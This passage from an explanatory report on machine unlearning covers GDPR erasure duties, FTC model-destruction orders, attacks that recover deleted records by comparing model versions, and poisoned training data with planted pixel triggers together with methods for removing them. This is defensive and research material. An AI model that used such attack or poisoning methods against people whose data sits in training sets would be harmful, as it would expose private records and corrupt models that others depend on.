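Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, controllers must follow the regulation's data-protection principles and be able to demonstrate that they do. After unlearning the patient's record, the company could keep the date of her request, the training code and settings, the dataset versions used before and after, and a note of which shard it retrained.

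This duty doesn't require exact unlearning, since a company could document a filter just as carefully. It doesn't require the cryptographic proofs described earlier either. When the EDPB explains how a controller can show that a model is anonymous, it refers to documents, audits and test results. The advantage of exact unlearning is that, if the records are accurate and the forget set is complete, they show that the new model carries no influence from the patient's data, whereas records of a filter show only that the company tried to block certain outputs.

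Many organisations have trouble with much simpler deletions. In the 2025 review, 17 authorities found controllers whose procedures for erasure requests were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. One controller assumed that the right didn't cover personal data in emails. Others treated closing an account as erasure but kept the person's data in internal systems. Some claimed to have anonymised data when they had only masked part of a record or replaced a name with a code. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify erasures and be able to prove them, and it commends software that automatically records each deletion.

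These findings concern ordinary records rather than models, but they suggest that exact unlearning is likely to go wrong when an organisation looks for the data to remove. If it can't find all of someone's data in its own databases, it can't write a complete forget set.

Half of the authorities were also concerned about backups. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup isn't always advisable, because the organisation may need it intact after a cyberattack. But the organisation should record erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. Similarly, a company that goes back to a checkpoint saved before it deleted the patient's data has to repeat the unlearning.

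### Orders to destroy a model

European authorities can also act without a request from the patient. The EDPB explains that if a company trained its model unlawfully, an authority can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If the company cannot erase only that part, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether the company could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. A company that can remove the unlawful data exactly therefore has a better chance of avoiding an order to destroy its model.

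In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has gone further by ordering companies to destroy models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these orders to the 2019 Cambridge Analytica case. The FTC accused the company of collecting Facebook users' personal information under false pretences and using it to train algorithms that targeted political and commercial advertisements. It ordered the company to delete the information and "any algorithms or equations" that originated from it "in whole or in part".

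The FTC issued a similar order in 2021 against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app and trained a face-recognition system on its users' photos. According to the FTC, Everalbum had misled users about their control over this training and had kept their photos after they deactivated their accounts. The order covered the photos and any models or algorithms developed even partly from the data.

Later orders used similar wording, including one in 2022 against the former Weight Watchers over children's data and one in 2024 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. A 2023 order against the home camera maker Ring allowed an exception where deletion was technically infeasible. The FTC doesn't always ask for models to be destroyed. In a 2023 case over children's voice recordings, it let Amazon keep the models it had already trained, but barred it from building or improving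 models with recordings it was required to delete.

These orders go much further than a request to remove selected records. When the patient asks for erasure, the company removes her record and can keep using a model trained on everyone else's. Under an order like the one against Everalbum, the company must delete every model that used any of the unlawful data, so it also loses what those models learned from lawful data. Complying requires knowing which models used the unlawful data, but not how much it affected them.

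The company could presumably train a new model on lawful data alone, since that model wouldn't originate from the unlawful data. An approximate method would be harder to reconcile with the FTC's wording, because it adjusts the old weights, so the result still originates partly from the unlawful data. With SISA, if the unlawful records were all in one of 20 shards, the models trained on the other 19 never used them, but the wording doesn't settle whether the company could keep those models.

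Supporters of these orders argue that deleting only the data lets a company keep the benefit of misusing it. They also see the threat of losing a model as a deterrent. If the worst outcome were having to retrain without the unlawful data, a company might decide the risk was worth taking.

Wilf-Townsend objects that the penalty can be grossly disproportionate. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule because a single unlawful item in the training data is enough to require destruction of the whole model. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model on a billion documents and later learns that a supplier obtained one of them illegally. That document may have added almost nothing to the model's value and be unrelated to any harm the model causes, but the rule would still require the developer to destroy the model.

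Supporters often compare these orders to *disgorgement*, a remedy that makes wrongdoers give up what they gained from breaking the law. Wilf-Townsend replies that disgorgement must be in proportion to the unjust gain, and that the gain must come from the wrongdoing. The FTC's wording requires neither. He finds a closer comparison in cases where someone mistakenly builds a few feet over a neighbour's boundary. Courts often refuse to have the building torn down if the intrusion is small, removing it would be very expensive and the builder didn't know about it. The neighbour receives money instead. He thinks that courts should treat a model in much the same way if:

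- the unlawful data are a small and not especially valuable part of the training data;
- the developer had no reason to suspect a problem;
- retraining without them would be extremely expensive; and
- keeping the model would do the victim little harm.

Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's orders up to 2025 were plausibly reasonable. He is concerned about much larger models and private lawsuits, where the threat of losing a model could turn a small claim into a danger to the whole company. The *New York Times*, for instance, has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's language models trained on its articles. When he wrote, no court had yet ruled on the remedy, and no US statute or regulation specifically addressed it.

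He wants courts to consider less drastic measures first, including filters, further training, licence fees and machine unlearning. He notes that existing unlearning methods remove information imperfectly and can make a model less useful. Exact unlearning would remove the unlawful data completely, but it could weaken a developer's defence. He argues for sparing a model partly because retraining it without the data would cost too much. If an exact method made removal affordable, a court would have less reason either to let the developer keep the model unchanged or to order its destruction.

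### Deadlines, stored data and other people's copies

Under the GDPR, the company normally has one month to respond to the patient, and it can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. The CNIL allows it to batch requests and retrain periodically. A company that retrained every three months would need about four training runs a year, however many requests it received. As explained earlier, SISA would save it little if each batch contained many requests. Four runs may be affordable for a small medical model but not for a large language model. If the company can't retrain in time, the CNIL suggests using filters until the next training run.

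Frequent deletions can also affect people whose data remains in the training set. Shrishak points out that some groups are more likely than others to ask for erasure, and that deletions reduce a model's accuracy more for groups with few examples. He recommends checking accuracy for each group after unlearning.

Keeping the other patients' records so the company can retrain also conflicts with the GDPR's rule that controllers should keep personal data no longer than necessary. The CNIL doesn't require controllers to keep training data for this purpose when they can't identify the people in it. For example, a developer that has blurred the faces in a set of photographs doesn't have to keep the originals in case someone asks for erasure.

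The CNIL has also relaxed its rules on recording where data came from. In 2024, it told developers who collect text from the web to keep the address of every page they used. Its 2026 guidance no longer requires this, though developers must still document their sources. They can therefore store less information about people, but may find it harder to locate a person's text when she asks them to delete it. A developer can follow the guidance and still lack the data needed for exact unlearning. S3T doesn't need other people's data to delete a record, but the developer still has to know which slice contains it.

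Suppose the company had also supplied the model to three hospitals before the patient asked for erasure. Article 19 requires a controller that erases personal data to notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The CNIL applies the same idea to models, so the company must supply the hospitals with the updated model, if necessary under a contract that requires them to use a recent version. It should also encourage them to delete the old one.

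A hospital that has fine-tuned the old model on its own patients' records would lose that fine-tuning if it only installed the replacement. It has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model, because the patient's record will continue to influence the old one.

The hospitals have duties too. The EDPB expects an organisation that uses someone else's model to check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. The organisation should consider, for instance, whether the data came from a security breach and whether an authority or court has already found a violation. The check should be more thorough when the model's use poses greater risks to people.

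None of this works well once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama. A US court could order Meta to delete it, but the order generally wouldn't bind the people who hold millions of other copies, or the tens of thousands of developers who have built software on it. A court might decide that deletion would achieve too little to be worthwhile, but it might also think it unfair for a developer to escape the order by having spread the model so widely. Exact unlearning has the same limit. Meta could publish a new version trained without the unlawful data, but it couldn't make everyone stop using the old one.

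## What a correct deletion can still reveal

Old versions of a model cause a further problem, because people can compare them with the new one. In the earlier example of a mean, deleting the record 80 from 30, 40 and 80 changed the average from 50 to 35. Anyone who saw both averages and knows how many records each covered can calculate

3 × 50 − 2 × 35 = 80,

which is the deleted record. The deletion was exact, and neither average gives the record away on its own. By asking for deletion, the patient exposed a value that had been hidden while the company was still using it.

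If the company had never used her record, it would never have published the 50. But exact unlearning only requires the new model to match a retrained one, so it doesn't limit what someone can learn from the old and new models together. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) traces the privacy problem to this gap.

### Comparing versions of a trained model

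With a classifier, the model's confidence can take the place of the average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested whether someone who can query a classifier before and after a deletion can tell whether a particular record was removed. If the company trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, detecting the removal would disclose that patient's diagnosis. The researchers trained practice models on other data, deleted records and retrained, and then trained a second classifier to recognise the change in confidence that a deletion causes.

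The attack's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above a randomly chosen record that the model never used. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. On one decision tree, ordinary membership inference on the original model scored close to 0.5, but comparing the model before and after the deletion scored 0.89. Deletion reduced privacy most for models like this one, which had learned general patterns and had revealed little about individual records until then.

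Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, went further and tried to recover the deleted text itself from language models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Phi-1.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on a full dataset. They then fine-tuned the pretrained models again without a random 10% of the data, which exactly unlearns that 10% from the fine-tuning. The attacker knows the start of each deleted passage and tries to reproduce the rest. The attack favours words to which the old model gives a higher probability than the new one does, since the deleted text probably caused the difference. The attacker needs both models' weights, or saved records of the probabilities each model gave to possible next words.

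The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest of a deleted passage exactly:

| Deleted text | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
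| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Exact unlearning worked well against someone who had only the model from after the deletion. With Llama 2, most of the exposure came from the pre-deletion model alone. With Phi-1.5, someone who had both models could recover 1.7 to 2.8 times the share of passages recovered with the pre-deletion model alone.

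Wu and colleagues also made up 1,000 medical notes and assumed that the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The attacker recovered none of the deleted notes exactly using the new version of the model, 14% using the old version and 21% using both together.

These experiments cover fine-tuning data and fairly small models, and the attacker usually knew half of each passage in advance. Comparing the versions helped less when the original model had trained for longer, because it had memorised more of the text and the attacker could extract it from that version alone.

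A deletion can also expose people who didn't request it. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that people who request a deletion have typically used the model both before and after it, and finds that this makes it easier for them to infer whose records are still in the training data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests five unlearning algorithms on six datasets and also finds that unlearning can make the remaining records easier to identify.

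### Reconstructing the records that remain

One person's deletion can reveal another person's record. Suppose five patients have the values 30, 40, 50, 80 and 90, and a company publishes the median, 50. The patient with the value 90 then asks for deletion. If the company takes the lower of the two middle values as the new median, it now publishes 40. She has learned another patient's value, which she couldn't have learned without deleting her own record.

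Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, but concede that perhaps the company shouldn't have published an exact median at all, since one always discloses somebody's value. They therefore looked for a task that a company can perform privately until it has to honour deletions.

The task they constructed uses a dataset of ordinary records and blank ones. There is also a fixed list of *n* counting questions about the ordinary records, such as how many of them have a certain property, divided into batches of *t* questions. The company has to answer one batch approximately, and the number of blank records determines which batch. The attack works as follows:

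1. Without deletions, the company can estimate the number of blanks, pick the batch and add noise to the answers. This satisfies differential privacy, and one small batch of noisy answers says little about any individual.
2. The attacker controls all the blank records. She deletes 3*k* of them, where *k* is the error allowed in counting the blanks. The correct batch is now the previous one on the list, and the company has to answer that instead.
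3. She repeats this until she has approximate answers to all *n* questions.
4. By a result that Dwork and Yekhanin proved in 2008, a suitable list of questions lets her work out almost all the ordinary records from those answers, unless the errors are at least on the order of √*n*.

She needs 3*kn*/*t* blank records. With a million questions in batches of 10,000 and *k* = 10, that is 3,000 blanks, compared with about half a million ordinary records in the construction. These figures only illustrate the proportions, because the theorem describes what happens as datasets grow. Under the theorem, the number of records she controls has to increase with the size of the dataset, but this increase can be as slow as one likes.

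Approximate unlearning doesn't prevent this attack, which works on any algorithm that keeps giving sufficiently accurate answers after each deletion. However, the attacker has to see the output after each round of deletions. The theorem also uses a weaker form of differential privacy than usual, with a δ that shrinks as the dataset grows but need not be tiny. Under a stricter standard, the attacker would have to control more records.

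Cohen and colleagues designed the task to make the attack possible, so the theorem doesn't show that a medical model or a chatbot would leak its training data this way. They also give a more ordinary example, an algorithm that groups numbers into two clusters and publishes the average of each. Deleting one number can make another switch clusters. If exactly one number switches, the attacker can calculate that number from the change in the averages. In their simulations, an attacker who controlled some of the data recovered other people's numbers this way several times.

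### A definition for the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose a separate requirement to protect everyone who hasn't asked for deletion. Let *A*(*D*) be the first output, and *A*(*D*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ) the output after the company has deleted the records *y*₁ to *y*ᵢ. The algorithm is *k-undeleted-safe* if there is a procedure Sim, called a simulator, such that for every dataset and every sequence of up to *k* deletions,

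Sim(*A*(*D*), *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ) ≈ (*A*(*D*), *A*(*D*, *y*₁), …, *A*(*D*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ)).

The simulator receives only the first output and the deleted records, and must convincingly imitate the whole series of outputs. If it can, an attacker learns nothing from the later outputs about the remaining records that she couldn't have worked out already. The symbol ≈ means the two distributions are close by whichever standard measure the company adopts. Stronger versions of the definition let the attacker choose her deletions as she goes.

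An exact sum meets the new definition because someone who knows that the total was 150 and the deleted record was 80 can calculate the new total of 70. A public bulletin board where people can remove their own messages also meets it. Both fail the stricter standard in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, under which nobody else may see any sign that the deleted person ever took part. An exact median fails the new definition because the median after deletion can't be calculated from just the original median and the deleted value.

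By design, the definition doesn't limit what the first output reveals, and it doesn't protect the deleted record, so it doesn't help the patient whose value was 80. Cohen and colleagues think she should be free to accept that risk when she asks for deletion, which is reasonable only if someone has told her about it.

A company could also satisfy the definition by publishing a median once and ignoring every deletion request, since later outputs would reveal nothing new. The definition therefore can't replace exact unlearning, but an algorithm can satisfy both. Cao and Yang's method of keeping a few sums and subtracting deleted records might do so, especially if the company adds noise to the sums at the start.

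### Noise that protects both groups

How a company uses that noise determines who is protected. Suppose the company adds a random −7 to the total of 150 and publishes 143. After deleting a record with the value 80, it could keep the same noise and publish 63. The remaining patients are as well protected as before, because anyone who knew the deleted value could have calculated 63 from 143. But anyone who sees both totals can subtract one from the other and learn that the deleted value was 80.

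The company could instead draw fresh noise, say +4, and publish 74. The difference is now 69, which partly hides the deleted record. But each further deletion gives the public another noisy total of the people who remain. An attacker can add back the deleted records she knows about and average the results to cancel much of the noise. Both methods are exact because each publishes the remaining total plus noise from the same distribution that a fresh start would use.

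Kaplan and colleagues look for algorithms that protect both groups, which they call *private retroactive algorithms*. These have to meet two conditions:

- **Privacy:** adding or removing one update (the arrival or deletion of a record) barely changes the distribution of the entire series of outputs.
- **Retroactivity:** if two histories have the same surviving data from some point on, the outputs from that point on have exactly the same distribution.

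Retroactivity extends exact unlearning to a continuing series of releases. For totals, an existing technique called the tree mechanism satisfies both conditions. It assigns a random number to each of many overlapping periods, and each release adds, as noise, the numbers for the periods that together cover the time since the start. Over 1,024 updates, no release needs more than 11 of these numbers. Two releases may share some of their noise but never all of it, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the deleted record. The noise depends only on the time, so it holds no trace of deleted data.

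For a running count of *T* updates, the error grows roughly as (log *T*)^1.5. Any private method must have an error of about this size, so requiring exact unlearning as well adds essentially no error. Kaplan and colleagues get similar results for histograms and some clustering methods.

Exactness can increase the error when counting how many different values are present. A private algorithm that needn't be exact can track how often values have appeared and disappeared, and add little noise when this has happened rarely. A retroactive algorithm can't use that record, because the record depends on data that people have since deleted. Kaplan and colleagues prove that a retroactive algorithm's error must be on the order of *T*^(1/4) at some point during *T* updates, even if nobody ever deletes anything. For a million updates, that is about 32 times a constant. They leave open whether exactness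 can also increase the error in the hardest cases.

Neural networks are harder to fit into this scheme. Kaplan and colleagues give a general method that runs a private algorithm again at every step, on a random sample of the surviving records from a recent period. In principle the algorithm could train a model, but the company would have to retrain after every update, and a longer period would require more noise for the same privacy.

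### When requests depend on earlier outputs

SISA's exact guarantee assumes that deletion requests don't depend on what the model has already produced. That assumption fails if, for example, researchers publish an attack that identifies some of the people in the training data and those people then ask for deletion. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that such requests can break the guarantee even if the company carries out every step correctly.

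The example uses a dataset that contains two copies of every record, divided at random into three shards. Each shard's model gives the right label for records it trained on and no answer for any others, and the three models vote. The vote is correct only if a record's copies are in different shards, because then two models give the right label. This happens about two-thirds of the time, so with 300 distinct records the system labels about 200 correctly.

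Now suppose people delete exactly the records the system gets right. About 100 records remain, each with both copies in a single shard, and the system gets them all wrong. Retraining from scratch would divide the data again and get about 67 of them right. SISA fails here because the deletion requests depended completely on the original division.

Gupta and colleagues also tested this on three image datasets, where they could inspect each shard's model. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted images from half of the shards. After fresh retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others half the time, but SISA did not match this rate.

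The repair is to hide the random choices. The company publishes only the combined predictions, with enough noise to satisfy differential privacy with respect to the division into shards, which is different from privacy for the training records. It also fills each shard independently, so a record may land in several shards or in none. People's requests can then depend only slightly on the division, and the guarantee still holds approximately.

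The company gives up exactness and can make only a limited number of predictions. If each prediction uses ε′ of a total privacy budget of ε, the company has to retrain everything after about

ε² / (8ε′² ln(1/δ))

predictions. With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 22. A smaller ε′ allows more predictions but makes each one noisier. Gupta and colleagues accept that their theorem won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, adding much less noise during training was enough to defeat the attack, with a modest loss of accuracy, but that result covers only the attack they tried.

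This problem doesn't affect methods that make no random choices, such as subtracting from a stored sum, or complete retraining with fresh randomness. But *Forget Unlearning* warns that even complete retraining may not protect a deleted record, because the deletion requests can carry information. Suppose someone learns a patient's diagnosis from the first model. After the patient's record is deleted, he has Bob's record deleted if she had the disease and Charlie's if she didn't. Even if the company retrains perfectly each time, anyone who knows the plan and can tell from the final model alone which man's record remains can work out her diagnosis. *Forget Unlearning* therefore relies on differential privacy for the records themselves.

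### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to withhold old versions of the model. This doesn't make the model less accurate or the deletion less exact, and it protects the patient from anyone who first uses the model after the deletion. It doesn't work against people who downloaded the old weights or saved the old model's answers. It also makes outside checks harder, because a user who planted a mark in her data has to compare the model's behaviour before and after the deletion.

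A company can also show users less of the model's output. Chen and colleagues found that their attack still worked when the model gave only its top label's confidence, but not when it gave the label alone. According to a survey, *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (2024), Lu and others later got around that defence by slightly altering the input and observing how the labels from the model's two versions changed.

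Batching requests keeps the deletion exact but makes people wait. If the records 40 and 80 are deleted together, the average goes from 50 to 30, and an observer can calculate only their sum, 120. Either patient could still subtract their own value from that sum to find the other's. Batching also limits the attack in Cohen and colleagues' construction, since deleting all the blanks at once would give the attacker at most two batches of answers, though she could respond by spreading her requests over many release dates.

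For language models, batching seems to help much less. Wu and colleagues deleted a tenth of the data at once in their main experiments, and changing that share had little effect on the attack. They also added unrelated text during retraining to disguise the deletion, but even ten times as much as they had deleted reduced the attack's success only slightly and more than doubled the computation. A model retrained this way also no longer matches one trained on the retain set alone.

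Adding noise during training worked better but damaged the model. When Wu and colleagues added enough noise that the attack recovered roughly as much as the old version alone revealed, the new model performed barely better on the retained text than one with no fine-tuning. Retraining with noise can still be exact if the original training used the same kind of noise, but then both versions are less accurate.

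Differential privacy also gives weaker protection to people whose records stay in more versions of the model. Suppose every version satisfies it with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, each training run uses fresh noise, and deletion requests don't depend on earlier outputs. If a patient's record was only in the first version, its inclusion changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of less than 1.11, however many versions follow. If her record stays in for 20 versions, the limits multiply, and the factor can reach 7.4.

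## Deleting examples and removing a behaviour are different tasks

A patient who asks for deletion wants the company to stop using her record. A company may also want to remove a behaviour from its model. Suppose a contractor mislabelled 500 of the 10,000 patient records by entering a harmless rash as a serious infection, and the model now makes the same mistake with new patients. If the company finds only 400 of the bad records, it can exactly unlearn those, but the other 100 stay in the training data and may be enough to cause the same mistake again.

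### Two targets for one forget set

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different problems and should distinguish them. Both problems start with a forget set *S*, which here is the 400 records the company found. The *full behaviour set*, *B*, contains every training example that teaches the behaviour, including those nobody has identified. Here, *B* is all 500 mislabelled records.

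To *untrain* the forget set is to match a model trained without *S*:

*A*(*D* ∖ *S*).

To *unlearn* the behaviour is to match a model trained without *B*:

*A*(*D* ∖ *B*).

In this vocabulary, exact unlearning is a perfect form of untraining. The names follow the difference between training and learning. Training reduces a model's errors on a fixed set of examples, and learning means the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. Untraining reverses the effect of particular examples, while unlearning has to generalise from those examples to others of the same kind.

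Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier shapes example, where the forget set is two circles and a star. After untraining, the model gets only that star wrong. After unlearning the behaviour "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still recognises the other shapes. The illustration assumes that a model trained without any circles or stars would fail on all of them.

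The two targets are the same when the forget set contains the whole behaviour set. Triantafillou and colleagues also mention that removing *S* might leave the model unable to learn anything about the behaviour from the remaining examples, but they don't expect this in practice. Something close to it can happen when very few examples remain, as with the stars.

They also point out that a partial forget set doesn't determine which behaviour to remove. If the 400 records all came from one clinic, the behaviour could be "mistakes this rash for an infection" or "overdiagnoses this clinic's patients". Each has its own full behaviour set and its own retrained model. A procedure that receives the same model, data and forget set in both cases will return the same distribution of models, so it can't match both targets unless it is also given a description of the behaviour.

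The right amount of change also depends on the target. If every record in *S* has a low memorisation score, leaving the model unchanged comes close to untraining, but unlearning the behaviour might require a large change. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) illustrates this ambiguity on TOFU, the dataset of invented authors. Most of the methods it evaluates there barely alter the model's internal structure, which could mean that they untrained the examples correctly or that they failed to remove a concept.

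Standard tests can mislead for the same reason. If a membership inference test finds no sign that the model trained on the 400 deleted records, that is good evidence of untraining, but the same test might still detect the other 100.

### Whether the remaining data teach the behaviour

The case against relying on exact unlearning to change a model's behaviour is short:

1. Exact unlearning removes the influence of the forget set and keeps the influence of the retain set.
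2. Examples outside the forget set can teach the same behaviour.
3. Exact removal of the forget set therefore guarantees that the behaviour will disappear only if the retain set doesn't teach it too.

The first premise follows from the definition of exact unlearning. Some methods remove more than the forget set, as S3T does when it switches off modules trained on a whole slice of data. But S3T chooses the extra records without regard to whether they teach the behaviour, so the company can't rely on it to remove the other 100.

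The second premise is a claim about data and won't hold for every behaviour, but it does hold in an example from Bogen and colleagues. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it without in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, and the character appeared in the training data only in personal photographs. The model can still generate pictures of him when someone enters his name. A company that retrained a model after deleting the copyrighted pictures might get the same result.

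An approximate method might do better if its effects spread from the listed examples to related ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confess What You Know*, using a language model that had learned facts about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. They applied gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make chosen answers less likely. For each of 20 fictional authors, they targeted five answers and left out five others that the model had also learned.

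The average probability of the targeted answers fell from 0.995 to 0.31. For the omitted answers it fell from 0.996 to 0.62, but for answers about unrelated authors it fell almost as far, to 0.66. Most of the drop for the omitted answers was therefore general damage to the model, and the forgetting had hardly spread from the targeted facts to other facts about the same author.

Kim and colleagues then added five answers per author that the model had never learned. This increased the damage, and the score for answers about unrelated authors fell to 0.41. Exact unlearning avoids this problem because listing an example that was never in the training data leaves the retain set unchanged.

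Forgetting sometimes spreads beyond the examples a model is trained to forget. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to forget the steps for a theft could also forget how to make a bomb. The researchers suggested that harmful answers have something in common inside the model. Facts about one invented author may share much less.

Deleting part of the behaviour set may still remove the behaviour if too few examples remain to teach it, but deleting even all the obvious examples does not guarantee its removal. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can produce a particular phone number from its general knowledge of phone numbers, even if that number never appeared in its training data. Users can also supply deleted information in their questions, and the model may then act as if it had never forgotten it.

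The argument also depends on the existence of a full behaviour set. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that there may not be one for general capabilities such as detecting edges in images. Almost any photograph could help to teach edge detection, so there is no natural subset to leave out, and they say that removing such a capability may need a different definition. Even for narrower behaviours, people who work on large pretrained language models usually don't know which training examples were responsible, and the examples in their forget sets may never have been in the training data.

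### Finding only some of the bad data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured how much of the bad data a developer has to find. They used the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PCam, a set of lymph-node scans labelled by whether they show cancer that has spread. They manipulated the training data in two ways:

- To plant a trigger, they turned 0.3% of an image's pixels white in the bottom right corner and changed its label to one fixed class. For CIFAR's small images, that is about three pixels. The model learns to connect the white corner with that label, as with the coloured square described earlier.
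- To confuse two classes, they swapped the labels of half the images in each. They did this with cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and with maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100.

They manipulated 1% of the training images in most tests, but 10% for the cats and dogs, because swapped labels have a weaker effect. The trigger was the only manipulation they tested on PCam.

They then assumed the developer had found a random 10% of the manipulated images, 20%, and so on up to 100%. For each share, they retrained a model from scratch without the images found and also tried four approximate methods. They measured how often each model correctly labelled new images that contained the trigger or belonged to the two confused classes.

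When the developer had identified all the manipulated images, retraining worked best. With the trigger, it brought no improvement if the developer had found fewer than 80% of the manipulated images, and finding 80% still didn't remove the effect. It also did poorly on the medical scans until the developer had found most of the manipulated ones. With swapped labels, the retrained model's accuracy improved steadily as the developer found more of the mislabelled images.

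The failure at 80% is less surprising given how few poisoned images are enough for an attack to work. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, of which 500 contained the trigger. A developer who finds and deletes 400 of those leaves 100 among 49,600, or about 0.2%. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they planted the trigger in only 0.2% of the images from the start.

The percentage of manipulated images found is a poor measure of success, because the attack depends on how many remain. If *t* of them are enough to teach the trigger and the attacker plants *m*, the developer has to find a share greater than 1 − *t*/*m*. For *t* = 100, that means more than 80% of 500 images, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. The value of *t* will vary with the model and the attack.

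A faster exact method such as SISA wouldn't solve the problem, because it would learn from the remaining images too.

The swapped labels probably had a different effect from the trigger because correctly labelled examples contradict them. After a developer finds 80% of the mislabelled cats and dogs, 1,000 wrong labels remain alongside 5,000 correct ones. No correctly labelled image contradicts the trigger, since every training image with the planted white corner has the attacker's label.

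### An approximate method that removed the trigger

One of the approximate methods, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the trigger from the CIFAR models when the developer had found only 50 of the 500 manipulated images. For each weight, the method estimates how strongly the errors on the forget set depend on that weight and divides this by the same estimate for the retain set. It then shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. This took 1.8 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining.

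The method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. Its results also depended heavily on settings such as the ratio above which it shrank a weight.

Dampening failed on swapped labels. However many of them the developer had found, the model confused the two classes as much as before, and it lost some accuracy on other images. Goel and colleagues explain this using the ratios. With the trigger, a few weights had extremely high ratios, some around 800, so the method could disable the trigger by shrinking those weights. With swapped labels, no ratio reached 200, and the confusion seemed to be spread over many weights that the model also needed for other things.

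On the medical scans, dampening again worked with a small share identified. So did Scrub, which pushes the model away from its original answers on the forget set. These scans have only two possible labels, so moving away from the wrong one leads to the right one.

Dampening succeeds here by departing from the exact standard, which requires matching a model retrained without the deleted images. When the developer has found only 50 of the 500 images, that retrained model still responds to the trigger, so an exact procedure must return a model that does too.

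A developer might prefer to use the images already found to search for the others, and then retrain. Anyone who noticed the white corner could look for it in every picture, but Goel and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't know what the manipulation is. They cite results from learning theory suggesting that the search may be impossible when few examples are known, the data are complex and the manipulation is hard to detect, which attackers usually try to ensure.

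### Later work on partial identification

Goel and colleagues published these results in 2024, and newer methods do better. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues found in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) that the outcome depends on the *regularity* of the bad data as well as the share identified. Random labelling mistakes have low regularity because they have nothing in common. If a few remain, the model may learn those wrong labels, but the damage doesn't spread to other images. A trigger has high regularity, so a few leftover examples can teach the model a rule that applies to every image containing the trigger. Swapped labels fall in between.

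Most earlier methods worked for one kind of bad data and failed on others, which is risky for a developer who doesn't know which kind they have. REM is designed to handle all of them in four steps:

1. Add spare neurons to the trained network.
2. Adjust the original network so that it no longer gives the wrong labels to the identified examples. This step doesn't use the retain set, which could teach the bad pattern again.
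3. Train the enlarged network on all the data to restore its accuracy, sending every identified example through the same group of spare neurons. The aim is for the spare neurons to absorb the bad pattern, including whatever the unidentified examples teach.
4. Delete the spare neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They averaged the results over three kinds of corruption and ten cases in which from 10% to 100% of the corrupted images had been identified. The original model labelled 35% of the corrupted images correctly. Retraining without the identified images raised this to 54%, and REM raised it to 81%. REM and retraining were about equally accurate on clean test images, at 90.5%, so REM avoided most of the damage that dampening caused.

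These tests also used small image classifiers, and REM comes with no proof that it produces a model close to one trained without the corrupted data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that retraining on a partly cleaned dataset is a poor standard for this task. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) addresses an even harder version, in which the developer no longer has the training data, only a small sample of similarly corrupted examples.

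Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, ask a related question about whole categories of data, such as toxic comments. They want to know which examples to delete, and how many, before a newly trained model loses the category. Let *p*₁ be the distribution of the unwanted data, *p*₂ that of the data to keep, and *p* the distribution after the deletions. They require

KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*) ≥ α and KL(*p*₂ ‖ *p*) ≤ ε,

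where KL is a standard measure of how badly the second distribution describes data from the first. The edited data should describe the unwanted category badly and everything else well.

They compared deleting unwanted examples at random with deleting first those that least resembled the data to keep. The table shows how much of the category they had to delete to halve the model's ability to recognise it:

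| Category | Deleted at random | Deleted selectively |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxic comments | 100% | 85% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% |

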